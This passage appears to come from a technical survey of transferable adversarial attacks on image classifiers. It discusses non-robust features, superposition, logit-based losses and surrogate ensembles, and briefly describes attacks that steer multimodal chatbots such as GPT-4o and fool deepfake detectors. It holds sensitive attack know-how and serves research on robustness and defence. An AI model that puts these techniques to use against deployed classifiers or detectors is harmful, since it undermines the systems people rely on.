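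A simplified model shows how shared patterns would align gradients. Suppose each network's score is a sum of $n$ functions of the image, one per pattern, and that the gradients of different functions are perpendicular and have length 1. If two networks share $k$ functions, the dot product of the networks' gradients is $k$. Each network's gradient has length $\sqrt{n}$, so the cosine is $k/n$. In this model, the measured cosine of 0.141 would mean the networks share about one pattern in seven. Real networks give some patterns much more weight than others, so this is only a rough guide.

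### Useful patterns that people do not see

As Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, many of the shared patterns are real regularities in the data that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

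$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps classify clean images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards features that predict the label, whether or not they are robust, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

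Ilyas and colleagues analyse two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the most accurate classifier gives coordinate $i$ the weight $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the first coordinate has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The best weights are then 1 and 40. The second coordinate alone identifies the class 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first.

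At the mean of the positive class, the score is $1 \times 1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$. An attacker can make it negative by lowering the second coordinate by 0.13, whereas the first would have to fall by more than 5. Every classifier that has learned the best rule has a gradient in the direction (1, 40), whatever its starting weights and training sample, so the same small change makes them all misclassify this point.

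### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real image data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels matched only the adversarial perturbation:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they picked a new class, either at random or by moving to the next class in a fixed order.
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the ResNet-50 assign the image to the new class, with a perturbation of Euclidean length at most 0.5.
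4. They labelled the perturbed image with the new class.
5. They trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on the original, unperturbed test images with their true labels.

To a person, the new labels look random in one version and consistently wrong in the other. The table gives the fresh networks' accuracy (in per cent) on the original test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad kinds of animal, and the perturbations there had a length of up to 3.

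| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random new class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score about 10%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

The next-class version is the stronger evidence. In the random version, a perturbation might make the image look very slightly more like the new class, and a network could learn from that. In the next-class version, the visible content points to the wrong answer, so a network that learned to call pictures of dogs "frog" would get almost every dog in the test set wrong. The fresh network gave the true class for 43.7% of the test images and the next class for only 16.2%. Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. Without the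 non-robust patterns, the fresh network learned the visible ones, giving the true class for 5.8% of the test images and the next class for 65.5%.

To connect this result to transfer, they trained five architectures on the next-class images and compared each one's test accuracy with how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. Architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool, including with targeted attacks. But five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture that is good at picking up faint patterns of any kind might reach high test accuracy and also be fooled often without sharing the ResNet-50's particular patterns.

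### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

In a published response, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that many adversarial examples have nothing to do with features of the data. To make such examples, he trained a ResNet-18 $f$ to attack and ten more, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, from different random weights. His attack minimises

$$J_f(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J_{f_i}(x', y)$$

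where $t$ is the attacker's chosen class and $y$ the true one. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. Nakkiran measured how often the results fooled a newly trained ResNet-18, and then repeated the next-class experiment with them. The table shows his results in per cent for a budget of 8/255.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
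|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Targeted transfer to a new network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| After relabelling: accuracy on true labels | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| After relabelling: accuracy on next-class labels | 40.4 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. He calls them "bugs", meaning flaws specific to one network.

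He also built a task with no non-robust features, in which a classifier must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. The images had a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule for this task withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had trained until it memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image.

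In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues said that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They also pointed out that the examples that failed to transfer were the ones from which networks learned nothing, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. I think this second point is essentially right, and that Nakkiran's objection therefore supports their explanation of transfer.

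Their claim that networks trained on the next-class images learn mostly from the non-robust patterns is weaker. They cited their own result of 43.7% against 16.2%, but Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD at 8/255 reversed the balance (23.7% against 40.4%). How much a network learns from the perturbations therefore depends on how the attacker makes them.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common the two kinds of example are. They first replicated the relabelling result on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. Then they attacked a ResNet-50 and ran each successful example through four copies of the network, trained from different random weights. They measured how far the copies' average output moved between the clean and the perturbed image, as a fraction of the usual distance between clean images of the two classes.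 If this fraction is close to zero, the example is a bug of the attacked network.

The share of examples with a fraction below 0.05 was 51.4% at a budget of 1/255, 32.3% at 3/255, 10.4% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. So small perturbations often exploit flaws of a single network, while larger ones nearly always change something that other copies also use. This is consistent with the steep rise in transfer as perturbations grow. But the measure is itself a form of transfer between copies of one architecture, so it isn't independent evidence of why transfer happens.

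A test by Crawford and colleagues gives some independent support. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to both kinds of example. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's class 95.1% of the time, whereas examples made with Nakkiran's method returned to their original class 85.7% of the time. An attack that has to work under random transformations can't rely much on such fragile flaws, which may be one reason input augmentation improves transfer.

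The same measurements may help explain why attacks made on SAM-trained surrogates often transfer well. With SAM, the share of bugs at 1/255 fell from 51.4% to 9.2%, but the perturbation needed to change shared features stayed the same size. An attack on such a surrogate would have fewer flaws to exploit that other networks don't share. Crawford and colleagues compared SAM-trained networks only with each other, so they didn't test this directly.

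### Superposition

Another explanation of adversarial examples is based on how a layer represents features. A "feature" here is a concept, such as "has wheels", that the layer represents as a direction in its activation space. A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than $d$ features, some directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from a layer with 512 dimensions.

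The overlap means that pushing one feature disturbs others. Let the unit vector $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its strength, so that the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. Three features that share two dimensions can have directions 120° apart, with dot products of −0.5. Raising one feature by 1 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. Natural images activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that makes their interference add up.

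Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks whose interference they could calculate. The input has one block of numbers per class, and the correct class is the block with the largest sum. One linear layer with weights $W_e$ compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and another computes the logit of each class $c$ with weights $w_c$. For a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length, the best way to raise class $b$ relative to class $a$ is to move along

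$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_b - w_a)$$

The perturbations that PGD found pointed in nearly this direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Whether these attacks transferred depended on the training data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random weights on three kinds of input and attacked one network with examples made on another:

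| Training inputs | Arrangement of the class directions | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | Differs between networks | 5% |
| Correlated within pairs of classes | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Correlated in a cycle across all classes | Nearly identical | 98% |

The networks in the first row were in superposition and had adversarial examples, but those examples almost never transferred. So superposition alone can explain vulnerability but not transfer. Transfer also requires different networks to arrange their features similarly, and in these experiments the correlation structure of the data made them do so.

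The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the logits, and used the angles between the class directions to predict how an attack would change the logits of classes other than the true and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, though those networks classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Networks trained from different random initial weights also had similar patterns of overlap, with correlations of 0.80 or more. In the theory, transfer depends on this similarity, but the transfer rates that support the theory come from the small synthetic networks.

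Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of standard networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM examples 128 and PGD examples 351. These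 results connect superposition to vulnerability, but Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in the ResNet-18 to test its effect. They suggest that superposition could also explain transfer, but don't test this.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Two networks can arrange their features in the same way but use different coordinates. Stevinson and colleagues prove that if one of their linear networks is a rotated copy of another, the best input perturbation is the same for both, because it depends only on the angles between feature directions. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a similar setting to distinguish attacks that change the input from attacks that change a layer's activations directly.

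Suppose one network computes the score $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the image. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give every image the same score, and an input-space attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds the same vector $\delta$ to each network's representation, the first score changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$, which can be quite different.

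A rotation by 90° in two dimensions shows this with numbers. Take

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (1, 0), \qquad \phi(x) = (3, 1)$$

and let a positive score mean the correct class.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Representation of the clean image | (3, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Score | 3 | 3 |
| Representation after a change to the pixels | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
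| Score | −1 | −1 |
| Representation after adding (−4, 0) directly | (−1, 1) | (−3, −3) |
| Score | −1 | 3 |

Both attacks have the same effect on the first network. Only the change to the pixels fools the second, because the second network rotates the effect of that change along with the rest of its features. With a rotation by $\theta$ instead of 90°, adding (−4, 0) changes the second network's score by $-4\cos\theta$. At 60° this is half the effect on the first network, and at 180° it makes the second network more confident in the correct class. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the average size of the effect is about 3.5% of that on the first network, and the attack is as likely to raise the second network's confidence in the correct class as to lower it.

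Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast among ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Input perturbations made for one network worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Perturbations added to a layer's activations lost most of their effect when transferred, and transferred best at the earliest layer tested. The researchers report the same general pattern for language models, where attacks on internal representations transferred only if the models' representations were closely aligned.

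This result doesn't rule out the feature-level attacks that later sections discuss. Those attacks compute their loss from the surrogate's intermediate features, but they use the loss gradient to change pixels, and the target receives an ordinary image. In the example above, an attacker could look for pixel changes that move the first network's representation from (3, 1) to (−1, 1), and the resulting image would fool both networks. Real networks don't compute identical functions, however, so experiments are needed to determine whether an image that disrupts the surrogate's features also disrupts the target's.

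### Shared backbones, pretraining and data

If networks share weaknesses because they learned from similar data, training on similar data should increase transfer even between different architectures. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested this on 60 networks that classify face images as real or manipulated. The networks covered every combination of six backbones (three CNNs and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets with different types of manipulation.

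Mamede and colleagues used each detector in turn as the surrogate and attacked 2,000 manipulated images at a budget of 8/255. They used AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods, and CW-EOT, which averages its loss over random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. An attack succeeded if the target classified as real an image that it had correctly detected as fake before the attack. To isolate each factor, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other factors fixed. The table gives the increase in success rate from sharing each factor, in percentage points.

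| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same family (CNN or transformer), different backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences are statistically significant. Under AutoAttack, the backbone matters most, but under CW-EOT, pretraining and training data each matter more than the backbone. CW-EOT also transferred better overall, with a mean success rate of 19.5%, compared with 7.2% for AutoAttack. One would expect these results if random transformations steer an attack away from the flaws of one network and towards patterns learned from data. The two attacks also differ in other ways, including their loss functions, so the transformations may not fully explain the results.

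Part of the backbone effect may come from shared weights, because detectors with the same backbone and the same pretraining probably started from the same pretrained network. Shared weights can't explain most of the pretraining effect, because about 86% of the comparisons behind it involve two different backbones, which can't share a full set of starting weights. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once and didn't measure gradients or representations, so the experiment shows which shared factors are associated with transfer but not what the networks had learned in common.

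Low average transfer also hid how vulnerable the detectors were to an attacker who could choose among surrogates. For each image, Mamede and colleagues picked the most effective adversarial example from either attack, excluding surrogates that shared the target's backbone or full training set. At least one example succeeded for 64.5% of the images, averaged over the targets. A real attacker would need feedback from the target to find the right example and reach this rate. The test also didn't exclude surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, which was one of the two factors that mattered most under CW-EOT.

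## Losses computed at the logits, and logits fused across models

Networks that rely on the same patterns tend to respond similarly to the same change in pixels. Finding a change that fools them still takes a search, which the loss function guides. Most attacks use cross-entropy, which works fairly well when any wrong class will do. In targeted attacks, the search stops making progress with cross-entropy, and in some tests replacing it doubles the success rate.

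### Why cross-entropy stalls in a targeted attack

A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen class $t$. Written in terms of the logits, this loss is

$$J(x,t) = -\log p_t = -l_t + \log \sum_j e^{l_j}$$

Its derivatives with respect to the chosen class's logit and any other logit are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial l_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{l_t}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq t)$$

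The attack therefore pushes the chosen logit up with strength $1 - p_t$ and pushes the other logits down with the same total strength. If only one other class has non-negligible probability, the strength is 0.5 when the two logits are equal, 0.0025 when the chosen logit is higher by 6, and 0.00005 when it is higher by 10. The surrogate usually gives the chosen class a probability near 1 early in the attack, and from then on the gradient is close to zero.

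In an untargeted attack, by contrast, the loss gradient with respect to the true class's logit has magnitude $1 - p_y$, which is small while the surrogate is still confident in the true class and grows towards 1 as the attack succeeds.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, solved the problem by leaving out the softmax. Their logit loss is $-l_t$, so its derivative with respect to the target logit is always −1. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, combined with momentum, DIM and TIM. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another CNN, cross-entropy succeeded 26.9% of the time after 20 iterations and 42.6% after 300. The logit loss succeeded 29.3% of the time after 20 iterations and 72.5% after 300. Earlier work on targeted transfer had typically stopped at 20 iterations or fewer, before most of the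 difference appears.

The logit loss raised the success rate on VGG-16 after 300 iterations from 30.4% to 62.7%. On Inception v3, the rate was still only 9.4%. Of the back-end techniques, DIM produced substantial targeted transfer when used alone, while momentum or TIM alone made little difference.

The logit loss was also competitive with TTP, which needs much more computation because it trains an image generator for each target class. With a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP was slightly ahead on DenseNet-121 (79.6% against 75.9%). With four ResNets, the logit loss led by 99.4% to 92.9%, and halving the perturbation budget widened its lead (92.6% against 63.2%).

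The logit loss helps more when the target class is less plausible. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, cross-entropy succeeded more often than the logit loss (89.9% against 83.8%) when the target was the class ranked second on the clean image. When the target was the class ranked last of 1,000, the logit loss succeeded 52.8% of the time and cross-entropy 25.1%.

### The direction of the gradient

The shrinking gradient is at most a partial explanation. A sign step has the same length however small the gradient is, and MI-FGSM normalises each gradient before adding it to the running sum. An attack that uses sign steps would still move the full distance at each step with a gradient of 0.00005.

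A larger gradient doesn't lengthen a sign step, which also counts against part of Zhao and colleagues' account of Po+Trip, an earlier loss that makes the gradient grow during the attack. Po+Trip reached 54.7% on DenseNet-121, and they argue that its steps become too large and overshoot.

What cross-entropy does change is the direction. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, work out the gradient with respect to the features $\phi$ of the last layer, from which the network computes each logit as $l_i = W_i \cdot \phi + b_i$. Their result can be rearranged to separate size from direction:

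$$-\nabla_\phi J = (1 - p_t)\Big(W_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i W_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_t}$$

The sign step discards the factor $1 - p_t$, which is the part that vanishes. The weights $q_i$ add up to 1 and determine how much each rival class influences the attack. Because the softmax is exponential, the strongest rival usually gets most of the weight. If there are two rivals and one's logit is 3 higher, it gets 95% of the weight.

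As one remedy, Weng and colleagues propose dividing all logits by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax. This delays the point at which $p_t$ approaches 1 and spreads the weight more evenly across the rival classes. In the example with two rivals, the stronger one gets 65% of the weight at $\tau = 5$ and 54% at $\tau = 20$. At very high temperatures, every class has about the same probability. Because the weight vectors of all the classes average to roughly zero, only $W_t$ remains, which is the direction of the logit loss.

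Weng and colleagues also propose two alternatives that need no temperature:

- The margin variant divides the logits by the gap between the two highest. Once the chosen class leads, its rescaled lead over the runner-up is always 1, so its probability can never exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.731.
- The angle variant drops cross-entropy and maximises the cosine between $\phi$ and $W_t$.

The table gives their targeted success rates (%) after 300 iterations, using the same budget and kind of back-end as Zhao and colleagues.

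| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy ($\tau = 1$) | 42.7 | 29.1 | 0.6 |
| $\tau = 2$ | 67.7 | 53.9 | 1.8 |
| $\tau = 5$ | 77.8 | 66.1 | 6.9 |
| $\tau = 10$ | 77.0 | 66.4 | 9.7 |
| $\tau = 20$ | 74.3 | 63.6 | 11.1 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 62.4 | 11.6 |
| Margin | 76.5 | 65.7 | 12.0 |
| Angle | 77.2 | 65.2 | 0.5 |
| $\tau = 5$ with angle | 82.4 | 72.2 | 2.3 |

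Weng and colleagues attribute the gains to the logit margin, which is how far the chosen class's logit exceeds the others. They tracked 50 adversarial examples on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the margin rose quickly and levelled off, and then the top logits all fell together. The margin kept growing under the logit loss and at higher temperatures.

A growing margin can't be all that matters, though. Zhao and colleagues also tried the C&W loss, which raises the chosen logit relative to the highest other logit until it reaches a preset lead, and it did consistently worse than the logit loss. If the preset lead was large, this suggests that concentrating on one competing logit is a weakness. The temperature results for ResNet-50 are consistent with this, since success peaked between cross-entropy, which mostly pushes down one competing logit, and the logit loss, which doesn't target any in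 particular.

### How large the improvement over the logit loss is

Replacing cross-entropy helps a great deal, but which replacement is used matters less and depends on the surrogate. The angle variant is among the best on ResNet-50 but useless on VGG-16, and Weng and colleagues don't explain why. The margin variant works on both but does badly when the target class is implausible. When the target was the class ranked last, it succeeded 23.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss and 66.3% for the angle variant. In the same test, Weng and colleagues measured 7.0% for cross-entropy, while Zhao and colleagues reported 25.1% in what should be the same setting, so the gains over cross-entropy in that test may be inflated.

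The advantage also shrinks with a stronger back-end. When the attack rendered the image onto 3D objects before each gradient computation and used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success on nine targets was 53.4% for the logit loss, 55.5% for $\tau = 5$ and 57.2% for the margin variant. Against Google's image-recognition service, attacks using the three losses succeeded on 16, 15 and 12 of 100 images, respectively. These differences are too small to rank the losses.

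In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the logit loss and the method from *Logit Margin Matters* have nearly equal average success rates, 14.6% and 14.4%, on the seven standard models other than the surrogate. These results are hard to compare with the original ones because the logit loss fooled even the surrogate only 57.2% of the time. A later section compares both methods with targeted attacks on intermediate features.

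*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, applies Gaussian-based normalisation to the logits so that the attacker needn't pick a calibration for each new surrogate. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) measures attack strength by the rank of the class of interest instead of only the top prediction. More iterations strengthened the attack by this measure on both the surrogate and the target, which supports continuing after the surrogate is fooled.

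### Three ways to combine surrogates

An attacker with several surrogates can look for a perturbation that fools all of them. To get a single loss, the attack can average the networks' logits, probabilities, or losses. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) averages the probabilities. Dong and colleagues introduced logit fusion, which averages the logits, and compared it with the other two methods.

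Model $k$ has logits $l_k$, probability $p_{k,y}$ for class $y$, and weight $w_k$, where the weights sum to 1. The last column of the table gives the size of each loss's gradient with respect to model $k$'s logit for class $y$, before multiplying by $w_k$.

| What the attack averages | Loss for class $y$ | Push on model $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | $-\log \sum_k w_k\, p_{k,y}$ | $p_{k,y}(1-p_{k,y}) \,/ \sum_j w_j\, p_{j,y}$ |
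| Logits | $-\log p_y$, where $p = \text{softmax}\big(\sum_k w_k l_k\big)$ | $1 - p_y$ |
| Losses | $-\sum_k w_k \log p_{k,y}$ | $1 - p_{k,y}$ |

Suppose there are two classes and class 1 is the true one. Model A has logits (4, 0) and still classifies the image correctly, while model B has logits (0, 2) and already misclassifies it. With equal weights, the fused logits are (2, 1). The table shows the push on each model in an untargeted attack and in a targeted attack toward class 2.

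| | Untargeted: A | Untargeted: B | Targeted: A | Targeted: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.032 | 0.191 | 0.039 | 0.234 |
| Logits | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Losses | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.119 |

In the untargeted attack, averaging losses pushes B's logits 49 times as hard as A's, even though the attack has already succeeded on B. Averaging probabilities reduces the ratio to 6, and logit fusion pushes both models' logits equally. The attack may still progress faster on one model, because the effect on the pixels also depends on how sensitive each model's logits are to its input.

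In the targeted attack, averaging losses concentrates on A, the model the attack has not yet fooled. Averaging probabilities still favours B because it gives little weight to any model that assigns the chosen class almost no probability. The attack can therefore fail on one resistant surrogate. The case for fusing logits instead of averaging losses is thus clearest for untargeted attacks.

Dong and colleagues compared the three methods in untargeted attacks on four CNNs, using three as surrogates and the fourth as the target, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the target with MI-FGSM.

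| Target | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Logit fusion was also best on every target with FGSM and I-FGSM. In the table, it beats averaging losses by 4.4 to 8.7 points, which is less than the gain from using several surrogates instead of one; the best single surrogate fooled Inception v3 69.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition with logit fusion.

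They attribute its advantage to logits preserving finer detail about the models' outputs. The unequal pushes are a more specific explanation, and they would produce the order in the table. An attack can also fuse two sets of logits from a single network, which is the basis of the feature attack in a later section.

The 2016 paper had already shown that ensembles make targeted transfer possible. Its experiments used 100 images and five networks: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. At most 4% of the targeted examples transferred when they were made with one surrogate. When four networks served as surrogates, the success rate on the fifth was 38% to 46% for the ResNets, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. Each ResNet probably benefited from having the other two among its surrogates. The ensemble's perturbations were also about a third larger than those from a single surrogate, though enlarging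 the single-surrogate perturbations had not made the chosen class transfer.

The paper's formula averages probabilities, but these experiments used the Adam optimiser to compute a separate update for each network and then added the updates. Adam rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, which would have offset much of the imbalance between the surrogates.

### Why more surrogates help

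Gradient similarity explains much of the benefit. Suppose that $K$ surrogates have loss gradients of equal length, and that the cosine between any two of them is $\rho$. An unseen target has the same cosine $\rho$ with each surrogate. Averaging the surrogates' gradients cancels much of what is specific to each one, and the cosine between the average and the target's gradient is

$$\rho \sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}$$

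*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine of about 0.006 among small groups of ImageNet networks. This is much lower than the 0.141 that Zhang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but above the chance level of 0.0026. With $\rho = 0.006$, the alignment with the target rises to 0.012 for four surrogates, 0.025 for 20 and 0.041 for 64. It grows roughly with the square root of $K$ at first and cannot exceed $\sqrt{\rho} = 0.077$. Real surrogates are not equally similar to each other, so these figures only indicate the trend.

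Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, offer a more general theory. They treat the networks that an attacker might face as random draws $\theta$ from a population. An adversarial example $x$ then has an expected loss $L(x)$ over this population, and some example $x^*$ within the budget has the highest. The transferability error of $x$ is $L(x^*) - L(x)$. For labels of 1 and −1 and a squared loss, it can be written as

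$$L(x^*) - L(x) = L(x^*) - \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x) - y\big)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta\, f_\theta(x)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average output of all the networks. This is the bias–variance decomposition from statistics, except that the attacker wants both terms to be large. Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, although the two goals partly conflict.

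The equation is correct, but an example with a lower transferability error doesn't always fool more networks. Suppose the true label is 1 and the population has two networks. If one example makes both networks output −1, it fools both, vulnerability is 4, diversity is 0 and the expected loss is 4. If a second example makes one network output 1 and the other −3, vulnerability is still 4, but diversity is also 4 and the expected loss is 8. The second example has the lower transferability error, but it fools only one network. The equation also takes the variance over all the networks the attacker might face, so it doesn't directly show that variety among the surrogates helps.

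A second result concerns the number of surrogates. Yao and colleagues prove that the transferability error is at most twice the largest gap between the population loss and the average loss on the surrogates. They then bound the error using a measure of how easily an attack can overfit the surrogates. For fully connected networks with $d$ layers, this measure is at most

$$\frac{\big(\sqrt{2d\log 2} + 1\big) B M}{\sqrt{K}}$$

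where $B$ limits the size of the input and $M$ is the product, over the layers, of the largest weight norm among the surrogates. Quadrupling the number of surrogates halves this term, and smaller weights reduce it too. They recommend using more surrogates, more diverse ones, and simpler ones if the attack overfits, and they report that experiments with 54 models support this advice.

### How success grows with the number of surrogates

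Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 surrogates in targeted attacks on seven other image classifiers. They perturbed 100 images with a budget of 8/255 and aimed for five classes: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. The success rate approximately followed

$$\text{ASR} = a \log K + C$$

Each doubling of the number of surrogates therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. The slope $a$ depended on the target's architecture, and $C$ on the chosen class and other settings. With few surrogates, results varied widely depending on which ones the attack used.

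The formula can only hold over a limited range, because success can't exceed 100%. In untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see the trend. They also prove that the loss approaches its optimum at a rate of $1/K$ if the surrogates are independent random draws, but they point out that networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs aren't independent.

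When Liu and colleagues averaged up to 30 surrogates with MI-FGSM, the combined gradient shrank almost to zero. They call this gradient conflict and argue that it halts the optimisation. But some shrinkage is expected, because the averaging that aligns the attack with unseen networks also shortens the gradient. MI-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's length doesn't affect the step size, and the attack's success still rose as they added surrogates. Success rose faster with attacks designed to reduce disagreement between gradients, so these attacks may be worthwhile for large ensembles.

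They also attacked multimodal chatbots using 12 surrogates trained to match images with text. At 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned the attacker's chosen object when describing 99% of the images targeting "cat" but only 52% of those targeting "car". The average over the five classes was 86%, below the 90% or more given in the paper's abstract.

Large ensembles are expensive, because every surrogate needs its own forward and backward pass at each step. Yang and colleagues reduce the cost by drawing a few surrogates at random from a larger pool at each iteration. With 20 CNNs in the pool, a budget of 16/255 and MI-FGSM with logit fusion, average untargeted success on eight targets was:

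| Surrogates per iteration | Average, all eight targets | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 throughout | 72.6 | 54.7 |
| A random 4 of the 20 | 88.4 | 77.3 |
| All 20 | 93.2 | 85.5 |

Random selection gets most of the benefit of 20 surrogates with a fifth of the computation. The improvement on ViT-B, a vision transformer, is notable because every surrogate was a CNN. The strongest back-ends had less room to improve. For one that also penalises large gradients, the averages were 92.9%, 95.9% and 97.6%.

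### Equal and adaptive weights

Most of these ensembles give every surrogate the same weight. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that differences between the models' gradients can lead such an attack to a poor local optimum. It introduces SVRE, which corrects for this variance, and reports that it significantly outperforms earlier ensemble attacks. Among later methods, AdaEA adjusts the weights during the attack and reduces disagreement between gradients, SMER learns the weights by reinforcement learning, and CWA searches for flat regions of the loss where the models' optima lie close together.

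Wang and colleagues tested these methods in untargeted attacks, using the four CNNs in their benchmark as surrogates. The published averages include these surrogates, but the last two columns exclude them.

| Attack | Published average, 13 models | Four transformers | All nine non-surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 66.8 | 54.4 | 52.2 |
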